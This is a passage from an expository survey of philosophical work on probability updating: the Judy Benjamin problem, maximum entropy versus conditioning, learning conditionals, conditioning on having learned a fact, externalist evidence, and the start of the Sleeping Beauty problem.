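| 3 to 1 | 0.533 |
| 7 to 1 | 0.578 |
| approaching certainty | approaching 2/3 |

Unless the odds are exactly even, every message of this form raises the probability of Blue. Van Fraassen wrote that it was hard not to suspect Judy of "wishful thinking", since the likelier she is to be in the headquarters area if she is in enemy territory, the surer she becomes that she is among friends. Danger doesn't explain the increase, because odds of 3 to 1 for the Second Company area also raise Blue to 0.533. If Judy knew that a message with uneven odds was coming, she could raise the probability of Blue before hearing it. Prisoner a was in the same position when either name would have raised his chances to 1/2.

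A footnote in van Fraassen's article gives an argument for MRE that he credits to Peter Williams. In the limit, Judy becomes certain that she is not in the Red Second Company area. Conditioning on that gives Blue a probability of (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, which is also MRE's limit. If the right answer changes smoothly with the odds, it cannot be 1/2 for all odds short of certainty and then jump to 2/3. Van Fraassen later found that audiences overwhelmingly favoured 1/2, but he took Williams's argument to refute that answer.

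The refutation assumes that 2/3 is the right answer in the limit, and whether it is depends on the protocol. Suppose that headquarters knows exactly where Judy is. "If you are in Red, you are in the headquarters area" is true in three quadrants, and so is "if you are in Red, you are in the Second Company area". Both are true if she is in Blue. If headquarters always sends one of these two messages, and tosses a coin when both are true, then after the first message the probability of Blue is

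(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4) = 1/2.

This is the three prisoners puzzle, with Blue as the world in which the speaker has a choice. The answer would be 2/3 if Judy had asked whether she was in the Red Second Company area and heard "no". Williams showed that MRE agrees with naive conditioning in the limit, but naive conditioning may be wrong in that case.

### A space for headquarters' opinions

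Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, a paper first published in 1997, extend this kind of analysis to odds short of certainty. Van Fraassen had treated the message as an order to Judy to make her own probabilities fit the odds. They treat it as a true statement about headquarters' probabilities, which makes it an event that she can condition on, provided that her space includes what headquarters might think. They fill in the story with five assumptions:

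- Headquarters has a probability for each of the four quadrants.
- Before the message, Judy spreads her own probability evenly over all the sets of four probabilities that headquarters could have.
- Headquarters always sends a message of this one form, with whatever odds match its opinion.
- The odds it announces are approximate, which gives the message a positive probability.
- Judy trusts headquarters, in the sense that her probability for any quadrant is the average of the probabilities headquarters might have for it, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

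Under the second assumption, headquarters' probability for Blue is independent of how it divides Red. The odds therefore tell Judy how headquarters divides Red but nothing about its probability for Blue. Her average for Blue stays at 1/2 whatever the odds. After the report she hears, Red headquarters has probability 3/8 and Red Second Company 1/8. Ordinary conditioning thus gives the popular answer.

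Judy's probability for Blue stays at 1/2 even when the odds approach certainty. In reply to Williams, Grove and Halpern say that a probability very close to 1 for "headquarters, if in Red" is not the same message as "you are not in Red Second Company". They also warn that conditioning on an extreme value can depend on which quantity the speaker was announcing, as it does here. Suppose headquarters always announces its probability for the Red Second Company area, and the number is close to zero. Judy then expects headquarters to give the other three quadrants equal probabilities on average, so her probability for Blue rises to about 2/3. In both versions she learns that headquarters considers Red Second Company very unlikely if she is in Red, yet her probability for Blue differs.

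The result does not need all five assumptions. Grove and Halpern concede that there is no single way to spread probability evenly over opinions. Judy could spread it evenly over headquarters' probability for Red and, separately, over how headquarters divides the probability within each territory. Her probability for Blue would still stay at 1/2, because the result needs only independence, trust and an initial average of 1/2.

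The third assumption matters more. If the officer would have said something quite different to a patrol that he believed was safe in Blue, then his talking about Red at all is evidence that Judy is in Red. The radio also failed before he had finished, so she cannot be sure what message he was sending. And before she called, she probably did not have in mind a space of opinions that headquarters might hold. The construction shows only that 1/2 is the right answer to one natural completion of the story.

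### Learning a conditional

Philosophers have also treated the officer's message as an example of learning a conditional, a sentence of the form "if A, then C". The material conditional of elementary logic is true whenever A is false or C is true. If Judy learns "if you are in Red, you are in the headquarters area" and conditions on the material conditional, she rules out one Red quadrant, and the probability of Red falls to 1/3. Conditioning on a material conditional never raises the probability of its antecedent, A. Eva and colleagues accept that learning a conditional makes the antecedent less probable, and in *Learning from Conditionals* they argue that widely accepted Bayesian norms are enough to determine one correct way to update.

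McNamara (2024), in *Learning 'If'*, objects that the antecedent should not always become less probable. In one counterexample from the literature, a man sees a friend buying ski clothes and then hears that if she passed her exam, her father will take her skiing. He should now think it more likely that she passed, because the ski clothes are evidence for the consequent. The example therefore also counts against any rule that always leaves the antecedent's probability unchanged.

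Richard Bradley proposed a rule of that kind in 2005, called Adams conditionalization. It fixes the new probability of C given A, rescales the probabilities of the worlds where A is true to match, and leaves the total probability of A and the probabilities of the worlds where A is false unchanged. For Judy, it multiplies the probability of Red headquarters by 0.75/0.5 and that of Red Second Company by 0.25/0.5, which gives 3/8 and 1/8. Douven and Romeijn (2011), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, show that Jeffrey's rule gives the same result when the partition is Red headquarters, Red Second Company and Blue, with new probabilities of 3/8, 1/8 and 1/2. But the 1/2 for Blue is an input to that calculation, so the calculation cannot justify it.

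They support it with a different measure of distance, which exchanges the prior and the posterior in the formula for relative entropy. The distance added by changing the proportions inside Red is then weighted by the prior probability of Red, which is 1/2 whatever Judy does. Moving probability to Blue doesn't reduce this added distance, so the closest distribution leaves Blue at 1/2. The two measures look almost alike but give different answers, and the aim of staying close to the prior gives no reason to prefer either one.

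McNamara gets the same answer without a new rule by changing what a conditional means. In this account, which builds on work by van Fraassen, each point of the space is a sequence of worlds that starts with the actual one. "If A, then C" is true at a sequence if C holds in the first world where A holds. The probability of a sequence is the probability of drawing its worlds in that order from an urn, without replacement. If Judy is in Blue, the first Red quadrant in her sequence is equally likely to be either of the two. "If Red, then headquarters" therefore has probability 1/2 given Blue, just as it does given Red, so it is independent of Blue. Raising its probability to 3/4 by Jeffrey's rule (or to 1 by conditioning) leaves the probability of Blue at 1/2.

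Like headquarters' coin, the urn randomly determines which conditional goes with a Blue world. McNamara makes this random choice part of the meaning of "if", whereas in the protocol it is part of the speaker's behaviour. There are independent reasons for the finer space. Someone about to roll a fair die should give "if I don't roll a 1, I'll roll a 2" a probability of 1/5, but no set of the six outcomes has that probability. McNamara and Zhang also argue in *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating* that intuitive judgements like these do not expose a person to a series of bets on which she is sure to lose overall, though they appear to. Still, Judy cannot learn from the meaning of "if" why the officer chose to talk about Red.

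MRE also has defenders. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) argues that an intuitive approach to Judy's case supports the MRE answer, and that people expect 1/2 only because they assume independence. This is a fair challenge to Grove and Halpern, whose result depends on such an assumption. Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, offers a way to make sense of MRE's preference for Blue. As McCutcheon (2019) describes it in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, Judy charitably assumes that her informant has left out nothing relevant. McCutcheon adds a new example that favours Douven and Romeijn's measure. Vasudevan's reading turns MRE into an assumption about how the speaker chooses what to report, and so raises the question of which protocol would make MRE correct.

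### Why no protocol yields the entropy answer

Suppose that headquarters has a clue that points to either the headquarters area or the Second Company area. If Judy is in Red, the clue points to the correct area with probability 3/4. If she is in Blue, the clue is unrelated to which area she is in, and it points to the headquarters area with probability x. The officer announces odds of 3 to 1 for whichever area the clue favours. After the message favouring headquarters, the probability of Blue is 2x/(2x + 1). After the other message, the formula is the same with 1 − x in place of x.

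If x is 1/2, the probability of Blue stays at 1/2 after either message. If x is about 0.57, the first message raises it to 0.533, the MRE value, but the second lowers it to 0.46. No value of x gives 0.533 whichever message arrives.

MRE raises the probability of Blue after every message that states uneven odds and never lowers it, so by the law of total probability its answers cannot all come from conditioning, whatever the protocol, unless Judy was certain to hear even odds. In 1986 Teddy Seidenfeld proved more generally that, under very weak conditions, no sophisticated space makes conditioning agree with MRE on reports that state a conditional probability. His result strengthened earlier work by Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony.

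Grünwald and Halpern show that even simpler reports, which give probabilities to two overlapping events, cause the problem. Let the events be "Red" and "in a headquarters area", of either army. Suppose Judy will hear that their probabilities are either 0.7 and 0.6 or 0.3 and 0.4, and that both reports are accurate. Her prior for each event is 1/2, so the reports must be equally probable for the reported probabilities to average to her priors. MRE keeps the two events independent, as they were in her prior, so it gives Red headquarters a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 after the first report and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 after the second. These average 0.27, but her prior for Red headquarters was 0.25.

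Their theorem covers any two events for which all four combinations of true and false are possible, and any two reports of this form. MRE can agree with sophisticated conditioning on both reports only if both are "Jeffrey-like", meaning that updating on one of the report's two probabilities already produces the other. With Judy's prior, updating Red to 0.7 leaves "headquarters area" at 0.5, so the report "0.7 and 0.5" qualifies. Plotted in a square with one probability on each axis, the Jeffrey-like reports form two lines that cross at the centre. Lines have no area, and in this sense the exceptions have measure zero. Even for a Jeffrey-like report, MRE agrees with sophisticated conditioning only if the condition for Jeffrey's rule holds.

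The theorem depends on there being exactly two possible reports. If Judy might also hear "0.7 and 0.4" or "0.3 and 0.6", with all four reports equally probable, then MRE's values for Red headquarters are 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12. These average 0.25, as do the values for each of the other three quadrants, so a protocol exists for which MRE is right every time. Such a protocol might arise if one scout reported on Red against Blue and another, independently, on headquarters against Second Company. But adding reports cannot make MRE right in the original problem, because every uneven message there leads MRE to raise the probability of Blue.

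Williamson (2011) defends objective Bayesianism, which uses maximum entropy to settle whatever the evidence leaves open, and accepts that it conflicts with conditioning. An objective Bayesian doesn't have to treat agreement with a sophisticated space as the standard. But if Judy takes this view, she has to accept that her probability of being in Blue will rise whichever uneven odds she hears, and explain why she doesn't raise it now.

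### Averages over many trials

Jaynes's die is a better case for MRE, because the report is an average over thousands of throws. That average is an event in a larger space whose points are whole sequences of throws, and conditioning on it there gives almost the same answer as MRE. Suppose a fair die averages 4.5 over two throws, so that they total 9. Four equally probable sequences give this total, and one of them starts with a six, so the probability that the first throw is a six is 1/4. With four throws totalling 18, the probability is 25/80, or about 0.31. As the number of throws grows, it approaches MRE's 0.35. Grünwald and Halpern note that many successful applications of MRE have constraints of this kind.

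The agreement is close but not exact, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility results. With thousands of throws of a fair die, the average is almost certain to be near 3.5, where MRE changes the probabilities very little. Brian Skyrms, who also studied the connection between the two methods, concluded that maximum entropy "escapes dynamic incoherence by a hair's breadth".

The same result gives a case where 0.533 is correct. Many thousands of patrols land independently, each equally likely to land in any quadrant, and headquarters reports that exactly three quarters of the patrols in Red landed in the headquarters area. If a patrol scores 1 in Red headquarters, −3 in Red Second Company and 0 in Blue, the report means that the average score is zero. A patrol picked at random is then in Blue with a probability of about 0.533. Blue becomes more likely because such an uneven split in Red is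 improbable, but less so when fewer patrols land there. The duty officer, however, was giving his opinion about one lost patrol.

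## Learning a fact and learning that one has learned it

Prisoner a learned something from a jailer, and Judy Benjamin from a duty officer. But people also learn things when nobody is choosing what to tell them, such as by opening a drawer or glancing at a clock. Suppose E is everything a woman has just learned. She could condition on E or on the proposition that E is what she learned.

Write L(E) for the proposition that E is the strongest thing she learns on this occasion. Conditioning on having learned E gives any event A the new probability

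P(A given L(E)) = P(A and L(E)) / P(L(E)).

When prisoner a learns that b will die, L(E) is the event that the jailer names b. Conditioning on L(E) gives him a 1/3 chance of living, while conditioning on E gives 1/2. Hild (1998), in *The coherence argument against conditionalization*, and Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, argue that the usual arguments for conditioning on E actually support conditioning on L(E). Hild calls this rule auto-epistemic conditionalization, Schoenfield calls it conditionalization*, and some later writers call it metaconditionalization. L(E) may be partly self-locating, meaning partly about who, where or when a person is, but Schoenfield treats it as an ordinary event in the proof.

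### A bookmaker in the prison

One of the usual arguments, from David Lewis, is that if a person plans to update in any way except by conditioning on E, a bookmaker can offer her a series of bets that she will accept and that together lose her money whatever happens. Zendejas Medina (2023), in *Just as Planned*, points out that this holds only where she is certain to learn E exactly when E is true. Hild found that without this restriction, the only safe plan is to condition on L(E).

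Suppose prisoner a plans to condition on whichever fact he learns, that b will die or that c will. In the evening his probability of living is 1/3, so he is willing to sell, for $2, a ticket that pays $6 if he lives. In the morning the jailer names one of the others, a's probability rises to 1/2, and he is willing to buy the ticket back for $3. He loses $1 whoever gets the pardon, and the bookmaker doesn't need to know more than he does. If he conditions instead on the fact that the jailer named that prisoner, his probability stays at 1/3 and his price at $2.

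Dutch book arguments face a standard set of objections. To answer many of them, Hild replaces the condition about bets with one about a person's preferences over time, the Diachronic Sure Thing Principle. The argument then doesn't need to assume that the value of several bets together is the sum of their separate values.

### Schoenfield's argument from accuracy

Schoenfield starts from a different argument, which Hilary Greaves and David Wallace published in 2006. They set out to show that conditioning on E leaves a person with the most accurate opinions she can expect to have. Schoenfield keeps their method but allows for more kinds of learning.

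The argument assumes that a single proposition can sum up everything the agent learns before she draws any conclusions from it. Schoenfield pictures the world "flinging" a proposition at her. If nothing new reaches her, the proposition is a tautology. There is therefore exactly one strongest proposition that she learns, so L(E1), ..., L(En) form a partition even when E1, ..., En overlap.

An update procedure specifies, for each proposition an agent might learn, her new probabilities after learning it. It must give the same probabilities in every situation where she learns the same proposition. Without this requirement, the best procedure would be to believe every truth and no falsehood, which she can't follow if she doesn't know which propositions are true.

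To compare procedures, Schoenfield needs a score for how close a set of probabilities is to the truth in a given world. The score must be strictly proper, which means that whatever probability function a person has, she expects it to score better than any other. The Brier score, which has this property, penalizes a probability by the square of its distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If a woman's probability of rain is 0.7, the penalty she expects for adopting x is 0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x², which is lowest when x is 0.7.

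The expected accuracy of a procedure U is then the sum, over every L(E) and every world w in it, of

P(w) × (the score of U(E) in w).

In the part of this sum that belongs to one L(E), dividing the weights P(w) by P(L(E)) gives the agent's probabilities given L(E). Because the score is strictly proper, those probabilities maximize that part of the sum. The L(E)'s don't overlap, so she can choose her response to each one separately, and the whole sum is greatest when she always conditions on L(E).

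The remaining premise is that the rational procedure is the one with the greatest expected accuracy. Schoenfield does not defend this premise, and concludes only that anyone who accepts it should condition on having learned the fact.

The prisoner's case illustrates the proof. The probability that a lives and the jailer names b is 1/6, and the probability that c lives and the jailer names b is 1/3. If a adopts x as his probability of living when he hears b's name, these two cases add (1/6)(1 − x)² + (1/3)x² to his expected penalty. This sum is lowest at x = 1/3, and the calculation for c's name is the same. Over both names, his expected penalty is 2/9 if he adopts 1/3 and 1/4 if he conditions on the fact and adopts 1/2. Conditioning on the fact therefore leaves him worse off than never speaking to the jailer, which would also have given him an expected penalty of 2/9.

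Greaves and Wallace summed over the E's rather than the L(E)'s. For prisoner a, this would count w_a twice, once under each name and each time at its full probability of 1/3, so the total weight would be 4/3. The penalty would then seem lowest at 1/2. Their theorem is still correct because they assumed that the E's form a partition.

### When the two rules agree

Schoenfield identifies two conditions behind that theorem. Partitionality holds if the propositions the agent thinks she might learn form a partition, and factivity holds if she is certain that whatever she learns will be true. Schoenfield proves in a lemma that both hold exactly when, for every E the agent might learn, the agent is certain that she will learn E if and only if E is true.

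If both conditions hold, she must learn the one true proposition on her list, just as an accurate speaker must make the one true report when no reports overlap. Conversely, if she is certain that each E is equivalent to its L(E), then factivity follows, and the E's form a partition because the L(E)'s do.

Schoenfield thinks that perfectly rational people often fail the first condition. A person might learn only P, or she might learn P and Q. The proposition "P and Q" entails P, so the two cannot belong to the same partition. The woman with the lost keys, for example, gave the kitchen a probability of 0.4 and the study 0.2. A tracker shows her whether the keys are in the house, and a beacon in the study has a 50% chance of detecting them if they are there. If she learns only that the keys are in the house, conditioning on that fact gives the study a probability of 1/3. But she would have had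 a 50% chance of learning more if the keys were in the study, so conditioning on having learned only that they are in the house gives the study 0.1/(0.4 + 0.1) = 1/5.

Schoenfield concludes that conditioning on E has the greatest expected accuracy only if both conditions hold. This is right if the accuracy score covers the agent's opinions about her own learning. If the score covers only her opinions about the facts, coarsening at random is enough, as with the blunt jailer, whose three possible reports overlap.

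In *Updating for Externalists*, Gallow (2018) gives a case that separates the two kinds of opinion. A ball is equally likely to be under any of three cups, and a player hopes to sneak a look under one of them. She may learn where the ball is, that a particular cup is empty, or nothing. There are thus seven possible pieces of evidence, each with probability 1/7. Suppose she learns only that cup 1 is empty. Her chance of learning this was 3/14 whether the ball was under cup 2 or cup 3.

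| Proposition | Conditioning on "cup 1 is empty" | Conditioning on having learned it |
|---|---|---|
| The ball is under cup 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The ball is under cup 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "Cup 1 is empty" is all she learned | 3/14 | 1 |

A player who only wants to find the ball can use either rule.

### Why the enlarging can stop

Even if learning E calls for conditioning on L(E), the agent need not go on to condition on L(L(E)), and so on without end, because the L(E)'s cannot overlap. Jaeger gave the same reason against a third space. If the agent always learns which L(E) is true, then L(L(E)) is equivalent to L(E) by Schoenfield's lemma, so conditioning on either gives the same result.

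In a footnote, Schoenfield applies this to Monty Hall. Some people would say the contestant learns "I gained the information that there is a goat behind door 2". Under the rule, the contestant then conditions on having learned that they gained this information. But this extra step doesn't change any probabilities if the contestant never misses what the host reveals.

Schoenfield's rule is also weaker than the principle that whoever knows something knows that she knows it, which generates an endless series of things she must know. The rule requires a person who learns E to become certain of L(E), but she reaches this certainty by reasoning. Since L(E) need not be something she has learned directly from the world, the rule doesn't also require her to become certain of L(L(E)).

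Van Fraassen and Halpern's theorem showed that some sets of posteriors cannot be obtained by conditioning, even in a larger space. *Superconditioning* (Huttegger 2024) proves a similar result, using as its test a general form of the reflection principle, which ties present opinions to expected future ones.

This depends on the agent being able to tell which report she received. Schoenfield herself gives reasons to doubt that people always can. A woman about to turn on her radio might learn that it is raining in Singapore. It could be raining there without her learning it, so this proposition violates the lemma's condition. The proposition that the radio is reporting rain also violates it, because the report could be on the air while she hears only static. Even a proposition about her experience of hearing the report can be true without her learning it, since that experience could include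 a British accent and a pause before "Singapore" that she fails to notice. Treating her evidence as facts about her experience restores the partition only if she can never overlook a feature of it that she might have learned about.

These doubts are also a problem for Schoenfield's rule, which makes the agent certain of L(E) whenever L(E) is true. She concludes more generally that if rational updating maximizes expected accuracy, there must be some class of propositions that a rational person is certain of if and only if they are true. She thinks the most promising option for people who reject any such class is to deny that rational updating maximizes expected accuracy.

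### The unmarked clock

Timothy Williamson is the best-known opponent of such a class. He holds that a person's evidence can be E without settling that her evidence is E, a view called evidence externalism. In one of his main examples, a woman glimpses a distant clock with no marks on its face. She learns roughly where the hand is, but exactly what she learns depends on the hand's actual position.

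A small version has four equally probable positions in a circle, numbered 1 to 4. The glimpse rules out only the position opposite the hand.

| Hand at | Her evidence | Conditioning on the evidence | Conditioning on having learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "4, 1 or 2" | 1/3 for each of 4, 1 and 2 | certain of 1 |
| 2 | "1, 2 or 3" | 1/3 for each of 1, 2 and 3 | certain of 2 |
| 3 | "2, 3 or 4" | 1/3 for each of 2, 3 and 4 | certain of 3 |
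| 4 | "3, 4 or 1" | 1/3 for each of 3, 4 and 1 | certain of 4 |

If the hand is at 2, her evidence leaves three readings open, but she gets exactly this evidence only when the hand is at 2. So if she conditions on having learned it, she becomes certain that the hand is at 2, even though her glimpse was too poor to distinguish 2 from 3. Using the larger space therefore leads her to a true conclusion that she seems unjustified in holding.

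If she conditions on her evidence, she ends up less accurate about whether the hand is at an even number than if she had not looked. Before she looked, the probability of "even" was 1/2. If the hand is at 2, her evidence leaves one even position and two odd ones, so the probability falls to 1/3. If the hand is at 1, it rises to 2/3. Wherever the hand is, the probability moves away from the truth, and her Brier penalty on this question rises from 1/4 to 4/9.

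These posteriors nevertheless pass the averaging test, and they would be correct under a different protocol. If the glimpse gave her a noisy reading, equally likely to be the true position or either of its neighbours, then after a reading of 2 she would be right to assign probability 1/3 to each of the positions 1, 2 and 3. In Williamson's story, however, the hand's position determines her evidence.

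Gallow reports that Robert Stalnaker and Bernhard Salow both deny that the woman knows how her evidence depends on the hand's position. Lewis thought that the possible bodies of evidence always form a partition, apparently because he took them to describe a person's experience in full detail. Each of these positions avoids the awkward last column of the table, but each requires a strong claim about what people can learn from a quick look.

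### Adopting a rule and following it

Perhaps the trouble is that the woman cannot carry out Schoenfield's rule. Aaron Bronfman suggested in 2014 that only procedures an agent can competently execute should be considered. Schoenfield replies that conditioning on E would not be the best procedure on that approach either, and that the result would be messy and different for every agent. She also says that her rule is as much information processing as the ordinary one, since the agent takes the proposition learned, puts an L in front of it, and conditions on the result. This would be a good answer if the woman could always identify the proposition, but at the clock she can't tell whether to put the L in front of "1, 2 or 3" or "2, 3 or 4".

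*Accurate Updating* (2025), an article in *Philosophy of Science*, makes the problem precise by distinguishing between following a rule and adopting it. To follow a rule is to end up with the probabilities it recommends, and to adopt it is only to plan to do so. A person whose evidence is that the time is between 4:04 and 4:06 may take her evidence to be "between 4:05 and 4:07" and condition on that. She has then adopted a rule without following it, and this can happen with ordinary conditioning too. Schoenfield's theorem ranks rules by how accurate people would be if they followed them. It ranks plans only for people who never mistake their evidence, and externalists think no one is like that.

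The article then shows that another rule can still have higher expected accuracy than conditioning on E. This rule is to condition on having learned E and having identified it correctly. If a person is certain that she will identify her evidence correctly, then by Schoenfield's theorem she expects this rule to be strictly more accurate. Expected accuracy changes continuously as her confidence drops, so she must still expect the new rule to be more accurate when she is slightly less than certain.

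Suppose that, on the four-position clock, she identifies her evidence correctly with probability r and otherwise mistakes it for the evidence of a neighbouring position, with either neighbour equally likely. Her score is the sum of the Brier penalties for her four probabilities. If she adopts conditioning on the evidence, her score is 2/3 whether or not she makes a mistake, because the true position is always among the three she leaves open. If she adopts the new rule, her score is 0 when she is right and 2 when she is wrong, so her expected score is 2(1 − r). The new rule is therefore still better whenever r is above 2/3.

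Gallow's own proposal does better still by allowing for mistakes in the update itself. He imagines a person in a room with a screen and four buttons. The screen shows a number and she tries to press the matching button, which changes her opinions, but her hands shake and she sometimes hits the button next to it. She can't see which one she has pressed. She cannot control her slips, but she can decide in advance what each button will do. The most accurate choice for button E gives any event A the probability

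the sum over all F of P(A given L(F)) × P(L(F) given that she presses E).

Here L(F) means that the screen taught her F. By Gallow's numbers, she presses the right button 80% of the time and each neighbouring button 10% of the time. Given that she pressed button 2, position 2 should have a probability of 0.8, and positions 1 and 3 should have a probability of 0.1 each.

| Rule adopted | Probabilities for positions 1, 2, 3, 4 after taking the reading as 2 | Expected penalty |
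|---|---|---|
| Condition on the evidence | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.67 |
| Condition on having learned it and identified it correctly | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.40 |
| Gallow's rule | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0 | 0.34 |

If her hands never shake, Gallow's rule is the same as conditioning on having learned the fact. If she hits each neighbouring button as often as the correct one, the rule gives each of the three positions probability 1/3, as with the noisy glimpse. In effect, she treats her own response as a report from an unreliable source, much as the hiker treated the villager's answer. The rule always passes the averaging test.

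A simpler repair would be to condition on which button she pressed, or on what she guessed her evidence to be. *Accurate Updating* objects that this is guaranteed to be the best plan only if she is never wrong about what she guessed, and externalists have no reason to accept that. The regress arises again, now about her guess instead of her evidence. Gallow's rule doesn't require her to be certain which button she pressed. After pressing button 2, she is only 66% confident that she pressed it.

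### A defence of conditioning on the fact

Zendejas Medina defends the ordinary rule for ideal reasoners, including those who cannot tell what their evidence is. He notes that the arguments from bets and from accuracy both show that a certain plan is best beforehand, and then assume that a rational person will carry it out. But people don't always have to carry out their best plan for the situation they are in. A poker player may plan to raise if she has the best hand. If she has it but the other players' behaviour suggests otherwise, she isn't irrational to hold back, because she hasn't learned that the condition of her plan is true.

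He says the same about the plan to condition on L(E). A woman who learns "1, 2 or 3" has not learned that this is what she learned, so she is not obliged to carry out her plan for L(E). But she has learned E, so she should carry out her plan for E. Conditioning on E is the plan for E with the highest expected accuracy over all the worlds where E is true.

Intuitively, a person should stick to such a plan. Someone decides that a raincoat would be better than an umbrella if it rains. The next morning she learns only that it is raining, but she takes the umbrella. It would be odd for her to explain that learning that it was raining made her reconsider what to do if it rained.

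Zendejas Medina adds an argument that doesn't involve accuracy. Suppose that on learning E, an agent adopts a probability for A other than P(A given E). If she is then offered a $1 bet on A at a price equal to her new probability, she will be indifferent between taking it and leaving it. But before learning E, she had a definite preference about whether to take this bet if E turned out to be true, and learning E gave her no reason to drop that preference.

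As Zendejas Medina says himself, his conclusion concerns the best response to the fact that E is true, whereas Schoenfield asks for the best response to having learned E. The difference matters for prisoner a. "If b will die, adopt 1/2" is the best plan over all the runs in which b dies, but a will carry it out only in the runs where the jailer names b, and it does badly in those runs. Zendejas Medina can fairly reply that a real prisoner also learns what the jailer said, so his evidence is more than "b will die". The difficulty remains for anyone who thinks that a person's evidence in a case with this structure could ever be just the bare fact.

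In an example of Salow's, which Gallow retells, a woman thinks there is a 1/3 chance that she is popular. She asks a friend who knows the truth to put a ball under cup 2 if she is, and otherwise to toss a coin between cups 1 and 3. The friend then shows her an empty cup, either 1 or 3. If she conditions on the fact that this cup is empty, her probability of being popular rises to 1/2 whichever cup it is. Further rounds raise it to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. Salow concludes that externalism is false, whereas Gallow concludes that externalists should stop conditioning on E. An externalist who rejects both conclusions has to explain why nobody could ever have evidence of this kind, and Gallow thinks that denying that anyone could "would strain credibility".

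### Later attempts to use accuracy

Das (2018), in *Accuracy and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, studies a version of the ordinary rule in which people start with the opinions they would have without any evidence and condition on everything they have ever learned. Das argues that any accuracy-based argument for this version has to assume that, whatever people experience, they can rationally be certain that their evidence is true and that they have perfect introspective access to it. Externalists cannot accept that assumption, so starting from evidence-free opinions does not solve the problem.

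In a 2025 article in the *Philosophical Review*, Meehan and Zhang defend conditioning on E by changing what the score measures. They add up a rule's expected accuracy across all learning situations, including those where people can't tell what their evidence is. They compare only "globally evidentially constant" rules, which respond to the same evidence in the same way in every situation. Among these, conditioning on E has the highest total. Conditioning on L(E) gives prisoner a 1/3 when Gardner's jailer says "b will die" and 1/2 when the blunt jailer says it, so the restriction excludes it. The result supports conditioning on E for someone who must settle on one response to E for every occasion. But a prisoner who knows which jailer he is dealing with has no obvious reason to ignore that knowledge.

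Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, proposes to change the update instead. Ordinary conditioning on E is "rigid", meaning that it raises the probability of E to 1 and leaves all probabilities given E as they were. Yablo thinks this is a mistake when a person who learns that E is true also changes her mind about how it is true. "b will die" could be true because a is spared or because c is, and hearing it from Gardner's jailer should make it more likely that c is spared than that a is. Conditioning on L(E) produces this change in a larger space. Yablo's rule, a relative of Jeffrey's, assigns probabilities to the different ways E could be true.

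Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, observes that nearly all of this work judges rules by how accurate people expect them to be from their own point of view, even when it allows that people may not know what their evidence is. Williamson is the exception, since he takes conditioning on the evidence as a basic norm and doesn't argue for it from expected accuracy. Beddor wants to derive the norm from how reliably a person's opinions track the truth. The four-position clock is a hard case for that project, because a woman who conditions on her evidence about the clock is reliably misled about whether the hand is at an even number.

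## Information about one's own place in time

Propositions about who, where or when a person is, such as "today is Monday", are self-locating. Facts about the time are unusual because they stop being true. Bradley explains in *Self-Locating Belief and Updating on Learning* why self-locating propositions are a problem for conditioning, which works by ruling out false possibilities until only the truth is left. Even a woman who knows everything on Sunday has to change her mind about the day at midnight. If she conditions on "today is Monday" while staying certain that today is Sunday, she ends up believing both.

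A space of worlds has no event for "today is Monday". An event is a set of worlds, so it is either true or false in a given world, whereas "today is Monday" is true at some moments in a world's history and false at others. Runs have the same limitation, because a run lists the reports the agent receives, in order, but doesn't mark how far down the list she is. The usual remedy is to divide each run into points, each consisting of a run and a time. "Today is Monday" is then the set of points that fall on a Monday. Philosophers often use David Lewis's centred worlds, which mark a person as well as a time. But if the agent starts with probabilities for runs only, she needs a way to turn them into probabilities for points.

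### Sleeping Beauty

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) introduced philosophers to a puzzle in which this choice matters. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. The wakings all feel the same to her, and she knows the plan in advance. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? Halfers answer 1/2 and thirders answer 1/3.

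A halfer can use a space with two worlds, heads and tails, each with probability 1/2. When Beauty wakes, the only relevant information she gains that this space can represent is that the researchers wake her at least once. That is true in both worlds, so conditioning on it leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. Lewis defended this answer in a 2001 reply to Elga. He assumed that Beauty learns nothing relevant to the coin by waking, since she knew on Sunday that she would wake.

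Elga includes the day in the probability space, which gives three possibilities when Beauty wakes: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so the two tails possibilities are equally probable. Elga then points out that the researchers don't need the coin until Monday night, and that Beauty's answer shouldn't depend on when they toss it, so we can assume they toss it that night. If she learned that it was Monday, the fair coin would not have been tossed yet, so heads would have probability 1/2. "Heads and Monday" is therefore as probable as "tails and Monday". This makes all three possibilities equally probable, so heads has probability 1/3.

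This derivation assumes that Beauty considers the two tails wakings equally likely. It also assumes that her probability of heads given that it is Monday equals the probability she would assign to heads on learning that it is Monday.

Lewis's answer keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 and gives the two tails wakings 1/4 each. Awkwardly, learning that it is Monday then raises the probability of heads to 2/3, even if the coin has not yet been tossed. Kai Draper and Joel Pust noted that a bookmaker could profit by buying a bet on heads from Beauty on Sunday and selling it back at a higher price once she knows it is Monday. Other halfers, known as double halfers, keep the probability of heads at 1/2 after learning that it is Monday.

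Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, gets all these answers from ordinary conditioning in one space. It has four states, because it includes the Tuesday after heads, when Beauty is asleep. Let α be the prior probability that it is Monday given heads, and β the prior probability that it is Monday given tails. Heads and tails each have a prior of 1/2. Beauty is awake in every state except heads and Tuesday, so

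P(heads given that she is awake) = (α/2) / (α/2 + 1/2) = α/(1 + α).

By the same method, the probability of heads given that it is Monday is α/(α + β).

| Position | α | β | Heads on waking | Heads on learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
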